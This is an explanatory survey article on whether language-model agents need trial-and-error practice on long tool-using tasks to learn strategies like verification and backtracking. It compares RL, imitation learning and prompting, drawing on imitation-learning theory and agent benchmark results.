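# Do language models need trial and error on multistep tasks with tools to learn how to carry out tasks?

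## What the question asks

A language model learns to predict text, and on its own it can only produce text. When software around it carries out its requests, it can also search the web, edit files and run programs. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it uses a tool, receives the result and acts again. Some runs last hundreds of steps.

Besides knowing facts, an agent working on a long task has to choose where to start, notice when something has gone wrong, undo mistakes and judge when to stop. Reusable ways of doing these things are called task-execution strategies, and researchers disagree about where language models get them. One possible source is practice, meaning training by trial and error on multistep tasks with tools. The model attempts a task, a check scores the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The other possible sources are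 ordinary text, recordings of other agents, and short exercises. Practice on long tasks is slow and expensive, so if nothing can replace it, how fast agents improve depends on how much of it developers can afford.

### An agent at work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, sends it a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model sends its final message.

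A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) write it as a series of triples (t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ), where t is a thought the model writes down, a is an action and r is what the tool returns.

Suppose a calendar program shows some events a day late, and an agent receives the bug report and the code. It reads the files that handle dates and writes a short script that creates an event and prints the displayed date, which reproduces the bug. The agent suspects the display function, which rounds times, and edits it, but the script still prints the wrong date. So it undoes the edit and prints the stored value, which is already wrong because the save function is dropping the time zone. The agent fixes that function, and the script prints the right date. Then it runs the program's full test suite, finds that a test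 for repeating events has started to fail, fixes that too, reruns everything and stops.

Detours like this are normal. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system for fixing real bugs, agents typically reproduced the problem, located the faulty file and then alternated edits with test runs, because the first edit usually did not work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 610 successful agent runs on command-line tasks and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them.

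### Strategy, knowledge and syntax

The calendar agent reproduced the bug before fixing it, tested each edit, undid the one that failed, traced the wrong value back to its source, and ran the whole test suite before stopping. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes four habits of this kind: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the goal). These habits are not specific to calendars, and they are separate from knowledge and tool syntax. An agent can know what a time zone is, what this program's date functions do, and the exact format of an edit command, and still fail at the task.

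Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *MindForge*, where agents had to rebuild programs from a compiled version without the source code. In two runs, by different models, the agent noticed that its program's help text differed from the original's and correctly identified the cause. One agent edited its code in the next action. The other stated the fix but kept rerunning the original program, and changed nothing until thirty actions after the failure.

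Lapses of this sort appear to be common in larger samples. Zhao's group also studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 and traced 57.9% of the decisive errors to the agent ignoring, forgetting or misreading information it already had, and 24.0% to missing knowledge. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an assumption without checking it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and it marked 72% as containing evidence against the error before the failure. Hindsight inflates such figures somewhat, since an overlooked clue is easier to spot once the outcome is known.

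Newer models still fail more often at finding a bug than at fixing it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) requires agents to discover bugs by using the software. Across 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the feature containing the bug, 43.8% found the root cause, and 41.0% passed the test for the repair. Agents that found the cause could almost always fix it. Some of the earlier failures seem to come from poor strategy. For example, one agent tested several fields on an account page but never tried the photo upload, where the bug was.

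### What each stage of training teaches

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Plenty of that text covers strategy, such as advice in debugging guides to reproduce a fault first, or forum threads in which people test one another's guesses. Much of the rest is finished work that leaves out the failed attempts that came before it.

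Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, describe it as a bridge between broad text and later tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a way to teach models to verify, backtrack and split goals, so that later training can amplify these behaviours. The data can include records of agents' work. For example, the research agent *AREX* (2026) was trained at this stage on selected steps replayed from long web-browsing trajectories.

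In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates given examples. For agents, these are mostly recordings of successful runs. Chen's group fine-tuned a model on 973 recordings of a stronger agent, drawn from a collection that averaged about 182 turns per run. The model was trained to imitate only the agent's thoughts, messages and tool calls, not the tools' outputs. Such data show what a competent agent did in each situation, but not what would have happened after a different choice.

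Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make its own attempts. The notation in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) helps to show the difference. At step t the agent has a history h_t of everything so far, and it chooses action a_t with probability π(a_t | h_t). Both methods adjust that probability. In their simplest forms they try to increase these sums:

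- SFT: Σ log π(a_t | h_t), over the steps of someone else's recording
- RL: Σ A · log π(a_t | h_t), over the steps of the model's own attempt, where A is positive if the attempt went better than average and negative if it went worse

The histories differ as well as the weights. A model's own attempts, called on-policy data, contain its own mistakes. An expert's recording may never include the situation of a calendar agent that has just edited the wrong function.

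A comes from the reward, which in most agent training is an outcome reward that, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, arrives only after the attempt is over. The agent gets 1 if the calendar tests pass and 0 otherwise, with no separate credit for the decision to undo the bad edit. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the common way to learn from this reward, which is to sample several attempts at each task and compare their rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for the successes and −0.25 for the failures. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same boost, including the misdiagnosis. Over many attempts, actions that make success more likely get a net boost. But if all eight fail, A is zero throughout and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of RL therefore needs a model capable enough, or tasks easy enough, for some attempts to succeed.

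In practice, developers combine these methods. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model trained first with SFT, in which agent data rose from 5.7% of the training tokens in the first phase to 68.9% in the last. The model was then trained with RL from human feedback, RL on reasoning problems, and RL on agent tasks. If a model trained this way can backtrack, it could have learned to do so in any of these stages or from its pretraining text.

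### One attempt or many

Researchers who want to know whether training added a strategy, or only made the model use it more often, usually compare two numbers. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts does. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the short derivation: if each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

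pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that fixes the calendar bug in one attempt out of ten has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of 65% and a pass@50 above 99%.

Agents with the same average pass@1 over many tasks can have very different pass@10 scores. An agent with a 20% chance on every task and an agent that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the rest both score 20% on pass@1. On pass@10, the first scores 89% and the second still scores 20%. Real agents fall in between. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 17.94% of a set of real bugs per attempt and 32.67% within six attempts. If every bug had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 69% within six attempts.

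A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the model can already produce solutions, but not consistently. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that pass@k describes only the current model and does not limit what the model can do after training.

### Three ingredients in one package

Practice on multistep tasks with tools combines trial and error, many steps that depend on earlier ones, and live tools. Other kinds of training include only some of these.

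| Training | Trial and error by the learner | Many dependent steps | Live tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on long chains of arithmetic | yes | yes | no |
| RL on questions that one search can settle | yes | no | yes |
| Imitating another agent's recorded runs | no | yes | no, only recorded outputs |
| Practice | yes | yes | yes |

Some tasks have steps that depend on the results of earlier steps, and extra attempts can't replace them. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. The agent must look up the director before it can look up the nationality, so if each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help. The number of dependent steps a task requires is its task horizon, which *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats as a property of the task, not the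 agent. A long log is poor evidence of a long horizon because, as Wang's group point out, repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations.

Zhang's group trained small models by RL on arithmetic word problems of up to 20 chained operations, without tools. Training for tool use often involves few steps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that multi-turn examples made up about 2.5% of one well-known training set and 1.1% of another. Models can also use live tools without further training. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) review methods that guide an unchanged model with prompts alone.

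Experiments that compare practice with imitation change two things at once, so if practice works better, the reason may be the model's own attempts or the live responses to its mistakes. If trial and error is what matters, practice on arithmetic problems might provide it using far fewer resources than practice on a software project.

### What "necessary" can mean

In the strictest sense, practice is necessary if a model cannot acquire a strategy without it. Zhai and colleagues use a definition that fits this sense. Training brings "capability expansion" if the trained agent solves a problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts, and "efficiency improvement" if both can solve it but the trained agent does so more reliably. No experiment can allow unlimited attempts, and theirs stopped at 64. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would almost certainly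 fail all 64 and look incapable. In practice, then, "impossible" means out of reach within any feasible number of attempts. One model that learns a strategy without practice is enough to disprove the claim that this is impossible, but a failed attempt to teach a model by imitation may only show that the recordings it imitated were poor.

A weaker claim is that models need practice to become reliable. An agent that repairs the calendar bug once in twenty attempts has shown that it can do it, but it is too unreliable to be trusted with the calendar. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets through ten such tasks in a row only 35% of the time.

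Practice might also be merely the cheapest way to train models. Suppose that enough recordings of expert repairs would make an agent just as dependable but cost five times as much. Developers would then all use practice, and its use in every leading system would be weak evidence that models can't learn another way.

It is also unclear who has to practise. The model that Chen's group fine-tuned did not practise during that training, but learned from recordings of another model, GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 learned its strategies by practice, then practice was still needed once. Hu's group also mention an early system that learned from recordings of people, rather than a model, browsing the web.

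Much of the dispute runs these meanings together. Someone who says that agents need practice to be dependable does not contradict someone who says that the strategies are already in the text. There are three main positions:

- Practice with tools is required, because models learn to carry out long tasks dependably only by attempting them and being rewarded for success.
- Text and examples are enough, because human writing and the records of capable agents already contain the strategies, and a model can learn them by prediction and imitation.
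- Short tasks do most of the work, because trial and error on brief exercises builds habits such as checking and backtracking, which then carry over to long tasks with little further training.

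## The case that practice with tools is required

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), the best-known statement of this position, argues that human data is running out as a source of improvement. Silver and Sutton expect the next gains to come from "experience", meaning data an agent generates by acting in an environment. They reason that data from an agent's own attempts improves as the agent does, while the agent eventually outgrows any fixed method of making training data. Their main example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error with proof-checking software, and won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

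Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physics by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by testing it against the world, which a model that only copies human reasoning cannot do. They similarly object to rewarding an agent based on a person's opinion of an action before its consequences are known, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the person underrates.

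These arguments are mostly about surpassing people. Silver and Sutton grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level", and fixing a calendar bug requires only competence. They also define trial and error broadly enough to include adaptation within a single run. On that definition, an agent that reads an error message and tries something else is learning from experience, even if nobody rewarded it for doing so in training.

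Dwarkesh Patel uses a more everyday example in a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position because they can correct a model only by rewriting its instructions. The model loses what it picks up during a session when the session ends, and he considers training loops built separately for each job a poor substitute for human learning.

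The analogy is weaker for training than for learning on the job. Each saxophone student only reads, while training on examples changes the model itself. Playing also depends on breath and lips, which are hard to describe in words, but a coding agent's actions are text. Patel expects written summaries of experience to be brittle mainly outside software engineering. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in a reply to the essay that people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and updating, and that RL could let a model do the same. He thinks current models differ from people in degree, because they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt.

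In online debates in 2025, some sceptics of rapid AI progress went further and argued that models need new practice for every increase in task length. They had expected reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, to learn one compact procedure that works on problems of any length. Instead, each model seemed to have a limit on problem length, which rose only when OpenAI scaled up training from its o1 model to o3. If agents have the same kind of limit, each increase in task length will require much more training, perhaps exponentially more.

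A model with one general skill can appear to have a fixed limit on task length, so such a limit doesn't show that the model has learned a separate skill for each length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) explains why. If every step succeeds with probability p and the model never repairs a mistake, it completes T steps with probability p^T. Its success rate falls to 50% at T = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 steps for p = 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore extends the limit about tenfold. How hard it is to learn longer tasks then depends on how hard it is to reduce errors, and four arguments suggest that text and examples can't reduce them far enough.

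### Text leaves out the failed attempts

Much published text is finished work, so a model learning from it is trained on many repairs but far fewer searches for the fault. The calendar project's history, for example, would show the lines the agent changed but not its first diagnosis.

Patel quotes the company Mechanize, which argues that internet data was enough for language processing but "not for getting models to become reliable, competent agents". Mechanize compares this to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little data no matter how much computing power was used. Patel sees the same shortage in computer use, where there is no large collection of recorded screens and clicks for pretraining. He concedes that ordinary text may already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work.

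This argument is about how much suitable data exists. Some text records failure, including bug reports and code review discussions, but the runs of working agents record it in much more detail. Most of the successful runs that Zhao's group examined included recovery from an error, so a developer who collects successful runs also collects examples of recovery. Someone had to make those attempts, though not necessarily the model that learns from them.

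### An imitator drifts off course

Even a complete set of expert recordings covers only the situations the expert got into. An imitator that makes a mistake may land in a situation that none of the recordings cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

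Suppose a task has T steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 (on course) and 1 (wasted). In the situations the expert reaches at step t, the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε_t, and these probabilities average ε over the T steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the imitator is where the expert would have been. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
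2. After that mistake it may, at worst, waste every step that remains, counting the current one. That is T − t + 1 steps, which is never more than T.
3. Adding up over all steps, the extra cost is at most Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T²ε.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the third line is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the final bound. It still roughly quadruples when the task doubles in length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points to problems where the loss grows this fast, so no proof can remove the square for imitators in general.

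Their remedy is a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far, including the new labels, and the cycle repeats. Its error rate ε is now measured on the situations it actually reaches, so it makes Tε mistakes per run on average. If each mistake adds at most u to the penalty over the rest of the run, the total added penalty is at most uTε.

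With one mistake per thousand steps (ε = 0.001) in both cases, and three steps lost per mistake (u = 3), the bounds are:

| Steps in the task | Imitation alone, T²ε | With correction, uTε |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 steps lost | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 160 | 1.2 |

The benefit of correction depends on u, the number of steps lost to a mistake. Ross and colleagues explain that correction helps when an expert could get back on course within a few steps. A wrong edit to the calendar's code sets the agent back only a few steps, because the agent can undo it. Deleting the only copy of the user's events could ruin the rest of the task, in which case u is close to T, the length of the task, and the total error again grows with the square of T.

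In DAgger, the learner acts and a teacher then tells it what it should have done at each step, so no rewards are needed. The derivation therefore supports training on a model's own attempts, but not RL in particular. RL is one way to train on those attempts when no teacher can label every step.

### When the penalty disappears

The square in this bound arises partly because it counts every wasted step as a loss. If only the final outcome counts, as in most agent training, a run can lose at most 1, however early it goes wrong. The same derivation then gives an extra failure rate of at most Tε, which still grows with the length of the task and is 20 percentage points for a 200-step task with ε = 0.001. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that this growth also disappears under certain conditions.

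The older analysis starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead ask how accurate an imitator becomes after training on n complete recordings. The SFT objective adds up the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, which gives the log-probability of the whole recording, apart from a constant. Training therefore fits entire runs, and longer runs are more informative. Suppose a candidate strategy makes an error once in a thousand steps. Ten recordings of 20 steps have an 18% chance of exposing the flaw, while ten recordings of 200 steps have an 86% chance. So although longer tasks offer more chances to fail, recordings of them also rule out more of the strategies that would fail.

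For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the imitator's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward possible, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. T does not appear. With an outcome reward (R = 1), a million possible strategies, δ = 1% and 10,000 recordings, the imitator's success rate is within 1.5 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000. A real neural network can represent vastly more than a million strategies, so the number is only an illustration. Experts that vary their actions, as language models do, are harder to imitate. The main error term then shrinks with √n instead of n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings, but with an outcome reward it still doesn't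 grow with length.

Language agents meet some of the conditions better than others:

| Condition | Do language agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions | Yes, standard SFT does this |
| The same network chooses the action at every step | Yes |
| The largest total reward doesn't grow with the task's length | Yes, if only the outcome counts |
| The learner is able to represent the expert's strategy | Often not, for example when a small model imitates a large one |
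| Longer tasks don't call for a more complex strategy | Often not, since long projects tend to be more complicated |

Experiments by Foster and colleagues show how much the last condition matters. They trained imitators to control a simulated walking figure and to play the Atari game Beamrider. Across run lengths of 50 to 500 steps, the gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same for the walker and narrowed slightly for the game. They then trained a small language model to imitate another that closed sequences of brackets in the right order, and the gap widened as the sequences grew. Their measure of the expert network's complexity also rose, and they attribute the widening gap to this. A 400-step software project is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since the agent has to keep track of more at once.

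In all these experiments the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's strategy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies imitators that can't. The paper measures how far the imitator's distribution over whole runs is from the expert's. Even if the imitator could get within a squared distance of ε², next-token training can leave it at a squared distance proportional to ε² times the number of steps. The paper also shows that every objective made of separate losses for each step can have the same problem, including those used in interactive methods such as DAgger, so having an expert correct a weak imitator's steps isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

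The case for practice is strongest when a small model is trained to imitate a much larger one. The small model may be unable to behave like its teacher throughout a long task, and trying to match the teacher at every step may be a poor use of its limited capacity. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for completing the task rather than for resembling the teacher, so the student can learn a simpler strategy that it is able to carry out.

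Foster's group describe a related benefit of interaction, which exists even on two-step tasks. In their example, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. An imitator needs a great many recordings to learn the first move. A learner that can act and ask for corrections needs only a few attempts, because it can learn to repair a wrong first move instead of copying the right one. An experienced engineer's choice of which file to open first may also be hard to copy but easy to correct. The researchers call their example somewhat contrived and don't estimate how common such cases are.

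### Whether mistakes breed more mistakes

The worst case in the Ross and Bagnell derivation assumes that an agent never recovers from its first mistake. Language models can do better, since their training text describes many situations that no expert recording contains. But they also continue whatever text they receive, and after a few mistakes the most likely continuation might be another mistake.

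Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a table of words, each with a number. In each turn it gets some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The researchers could edit the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers and measure the model's accuracy on a later turn. This separates the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a long record, which can also reduce accuracy.

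Models that answered without first reasoning became less accurate as the share of mistakes in earlier turns rose. Larger models could carry out many more turns correctly, but size alone didn't remove the effect. In these models, mistakes make further mistakes more likely, as expected from the drift argument, even though the right answer to each new turn is easy to work out.

Reasoning models' accuracy on later turns barely changed when Sinha's group filled the record of earlier turns with mistakes. The group suggests two explanations. RL may have made these models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation of the text, or the models may treat each turn afresh because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

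If RL is the reason, the result supports trial and error but not necessarily practice with tools. The test used no tools, and much of the RL behind reasoning models uses mathematics and programming problems that a model can answer in one reply. Short exercises may therefore be able to teach a model to keep working correctly after it makes a mistake. The task is also much easier than real agent work. After a wrong sum, the model still has an intact table and a clear next instruction, but an agent that misdiagnoses a bug can spend fifty steps in the wrong file.

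### A model has to learn its own weaknesses

Good strategy depends on who is carrying it out. Suppose that checking a time-zone conversion takes 2 steps, and that an unnoticed mistake costs 30 steps later on. An expert who gets 2% of conversions wrong loses 0.6 steps on average by not checking, so skipping the check is sensible. A student who gets 20% wrong loses 6 steps on average and ought to check every time. In general, checking pays when

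(the agent's own error rate) × (the cost of a missed mistake) > (the cost of the check).

The recordings show the expert skipping the check. A student that copies this perfectly but still makes its own arithmetic errors will do worse than one that ignores the example. Recordings of another agent don't show how often the student makes mistakes, and even recordings of the student go out of date as training changes the student. Silver and Sutton want training data that keeps changing as the agent gets stronger, partly because any static source falls behind in this way. Patel likewise thinks that much of people's value at work comes from their ability to "interrogate their own failures" as they practise.

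The problem arises only when the student is weaker than the expert, which is also when Rohatgi and colleagues' result applies. A student that could copy both the expert's conversions and its decisions would have the same 2% error rate and could safely skip the same checks.

A model's weaknesses can be learned only from its own attempts, but those attempts can be short. A developer could give the model a thousand separate time-zone conversions, count the mistakes, and write training examples that call for a check. Some habits are worth teaching without knowing the error rate. Running the test suite before stopping, for example, takes so little effort that it is worthwhile for almost any agent. Long tasks are more informative about weaknesses that appear only late in a run, such as forgetting an instruction from two hundred steps earlier.

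### A model can mistake its own actions for evidence

The last argument is that a model trained to imitate people may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2021 report by Ortega and colleagues, made this argument before language-model agents were common. People usually act on what they know, so an observer can learn from their actions. If a stranger leaves the house with an umbrella, it is probably going to rain. A model trained to predict people's actions learns such connections, and it may then apply them to actions it chose itself.

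Suppose the calendar bug is in the display function half the time and in the save function the other half. The recordings show engineers editing the right function and closing the report without running a test. The engineers learned by telephone which function was at fault, but the calls are not in the recordings. A model learns from these recordings that engineers edit each function half the time, and that the bug is fixed once an engineer has edited either one.

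Now the model works alone. It has no information about where the fault is, so it picks the display function at random. In the recordings, the fault was in the display function every time an engineer edited it. The model treats its own edit as if an engineer had made it, so it closes the report as fixed. But a random choice is not evidence of where the fault is. The probability that it is in the display function is still 50%, so half the time the calendar stays broken. Ortega and colleagues call such mistakes "auto-suggestive delusions".

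This differs from drift, because the model only encounters situations like those in the recordings. It edits one function and closes the report, as the engineers did. Its log would look like theirs, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the expert's choices depend only on what the learner can also see.

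The model should treat its own action as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside, and update only on what happens next. In the notation of causal inference, it should use P(fault | do(edit)), which here equals the original P(fault) of 50%, rather than P(fault | edit), which is 100%. At 50%, it still has to run a test. Ortega's group show that a model can learn this distinction if it chooses the actions during training and a teacher supplies the correct action. As with DAgger, the learner has to act but needs no reward.

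How often language agents face this problem depends on the recordings. When the teacher is another agent, its trajectory normally contains every file and test result it saw, so the student gets the same information the teacher had. Leaving out the teacher's reasoning can cause similar trouble, because a weaker student that can't redo the reasoning sees only a confident edit and not the reasons for it. Recordings can also show a teacher who doesn't know the answer at first, runs a test and acts on the result. Lampinen and colleagues have found that models can learn to experiment from such examples without any practice of their own.

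## The case that text and examples are enough

A chemistry student can learn from a textbook how to test an unknown substance, and then test one the book never mentions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that a model can learn the same way from records of other agents' experiments.

Their argument concerns a system of n variables, some of which affect others. The learner can set any variable to a chosen value, written do(X = x), and see how the rest change. During training it only imitates recordings of an expert, who works in two phases:

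1. Experiment: the expert sets each variable in turn, do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), and observes the effects.
2. Exploit: the expert uses those observations to reach a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible.

The first phase is the same list of actions in every system, so the imitator can repeat it in a new one. It then has all the information the expert would have had, so it can in principle choose the right action. This expert gets all its evidence from experiments that the recordings show, unlike the engineers who learned by telephone where the calendar bug was.

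### Copying an experimenter

Lampinen's group tested whether a model trained this way learns a general strategy or memorises particular cases. They trained a small network on systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in each episode. D never affected E in the training systems, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test systems. The network found this link by experiment, used it to raise E, and earned close to the highest possible reward. A network that had memorised which variables matter would never have used D for this. The network's choices also matched the expert's more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

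The result depended on the network being able to act at test time and on the recordings being varied. The network did much worse when it could watch the variables but not set them. The main experiment used 1,277 different causal structures. With 428 the network generalised less well, and with 195 it mostly failed to generalise.

Setting every variable is impractical in real work. A calendar agent, for example, can't print every value in the program. A second experiment had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The network soon learned to test each marked variable once and ignore the others, even on combinations that were absent from the recordings.

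Explanations helped in harder settings. In one task, the network had to pick the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture. It wasn't told which feature earned the reward, but it could alter objects to find out. It learned to do this much better if it also had to predict short explanations of the results. In another version, each rewarded object in training was unique in all three features, so the network couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Lampinen's group note that ordinary text contains many explanations of this kind, for example in scientific articles and descriptions of debugging.

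They then gave a written version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples that rewarded only two of the three features, and the test rewarded the third. Chinchilla chose its own experiments and could work out the new rule, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers picked the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did far worse with texture as the new feature, probably because it never saw an expert carry on after two failures. This fits the argument that models learn less from text that leaves out failed attempts.

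These experiments disprove the strictest claim for practice, that a model needs trial and error in training to learn a strategy of experimenting. They provide much less evidence about dependability on long tasks, because the expert was close to perfect, the worlds had a handful of variables, and the learner had few actions to choose from. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with active training to develop "more robust and generalizable causal strategies".

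### Skills that a model already has

Four examples are too few to teach a model very much, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed in its earlier training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader claim of this kind in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models have abilities they can't yet use, and he calls unlocking them "unhobbling". For example, models used to do badly at mathematics partly because they had to answer at once, and they improved greatly when users let them write out their steps. Aschenbrenner thought long tasks might be similar, because a model "already has most of the raw capabilities" and a small amount of RL might teach it to plan, correct errors and search for solutions.

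Aschenbrenner cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the same GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of agent tasks on its own, 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software. The gains show how much of a base model's ability can go unused, but not how much of the improvement required trial and error, because the later training included RL from human feedback. Aschenbrenner therefore disagrees with the advocates of practice mainly about how much of it is needed. He also agrees with Silver and Sutton that surpassing people will take something like the millions of games that the Go program AlphaGo played against itself.

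Prompting is a cleaner test because it leaves the model unchanged. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday tasks, such as making payments and sending emails, in nine simulated apps. The model completed 35.1% of tasks with no examples, 50.6% with one handwritten example, and 65.8% with two recordings of similar tasks. The two recordings also provided a good deal of the reliability that practice is supposed to provide, raising the share of tasks the model solved in repeated runs from 22.0% to 61.3%.

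Gupta's group compared this with published results for eleven ways of training another model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same benchmark. Only the best RL method did better, at 71.3%. The two models differ, so the comparison doesn't show what training would have done for GPT-4o. The recordings themselves came from trial and error. GPT-4o attempted 147 tasks repeatedly, with its earlier successes as examples, until a checker had accepted solutions to 141 of them. Although this involved no training, it used practice tasks and a reliable way to score them.

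### Better answers from the same model

GPT-4o had already been through several kinds of training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether a model that hasn't had RL on reasoning problems could match an RL-trained one if software only chose better among its possible answers.

Suppose a model could give four complete answers to a bug report. One begins by running a test and has a probability of 40%. The other three begin with an edit and have a probability of 20% each. The model will therefore start with an edit 60% of the time, although its single most likely answer starts with a test. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales:

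p_new(answer) ∝ p(answer)^α.

With α = 2, the weights are 0.16 for the first answer and 0.04 for each of the others, so the chance of starting with a test rises from 40% to 57%. Low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, raises probabilities to a power one token at a time. It would square the first-step probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance of a test would fall to 31%. Power sampling favours a first step that leads to one likely answer over a first step that leads to several less likely ones, which resembles planning ahead.

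No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of text. The software picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version, with odds based on how probable the model finds each. It does this ten times per block, without a reward or a checker. With α = 4, the method gave these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

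| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sampling at low temperature, a standard setting, already closes two thirds of the gap to RL in mathematics, and power sampling closes most of the rest. So this RL run mostly made the model give answers to which it already assigned high probability. But the run was small and used only one set of mathematics problems, so this may not hold for the much larger RL runs behind leading models.

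Applying the result to agents is harder. All the tasks were questions that a model can answer in one reply without tools. The method relies on rewriting earlier text, but an agent that has sent an email can't go back and send a different one. The method also needs a lot of computation, generating roughly 10T²/(4 × 192) tokens for an answer of T tokens, where 192 is the length of a block. For a typical mathematics answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times the usual number, and for an agent run of 100,000 tokens it would be about 1,300 times.

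### Knowing how and knowing when

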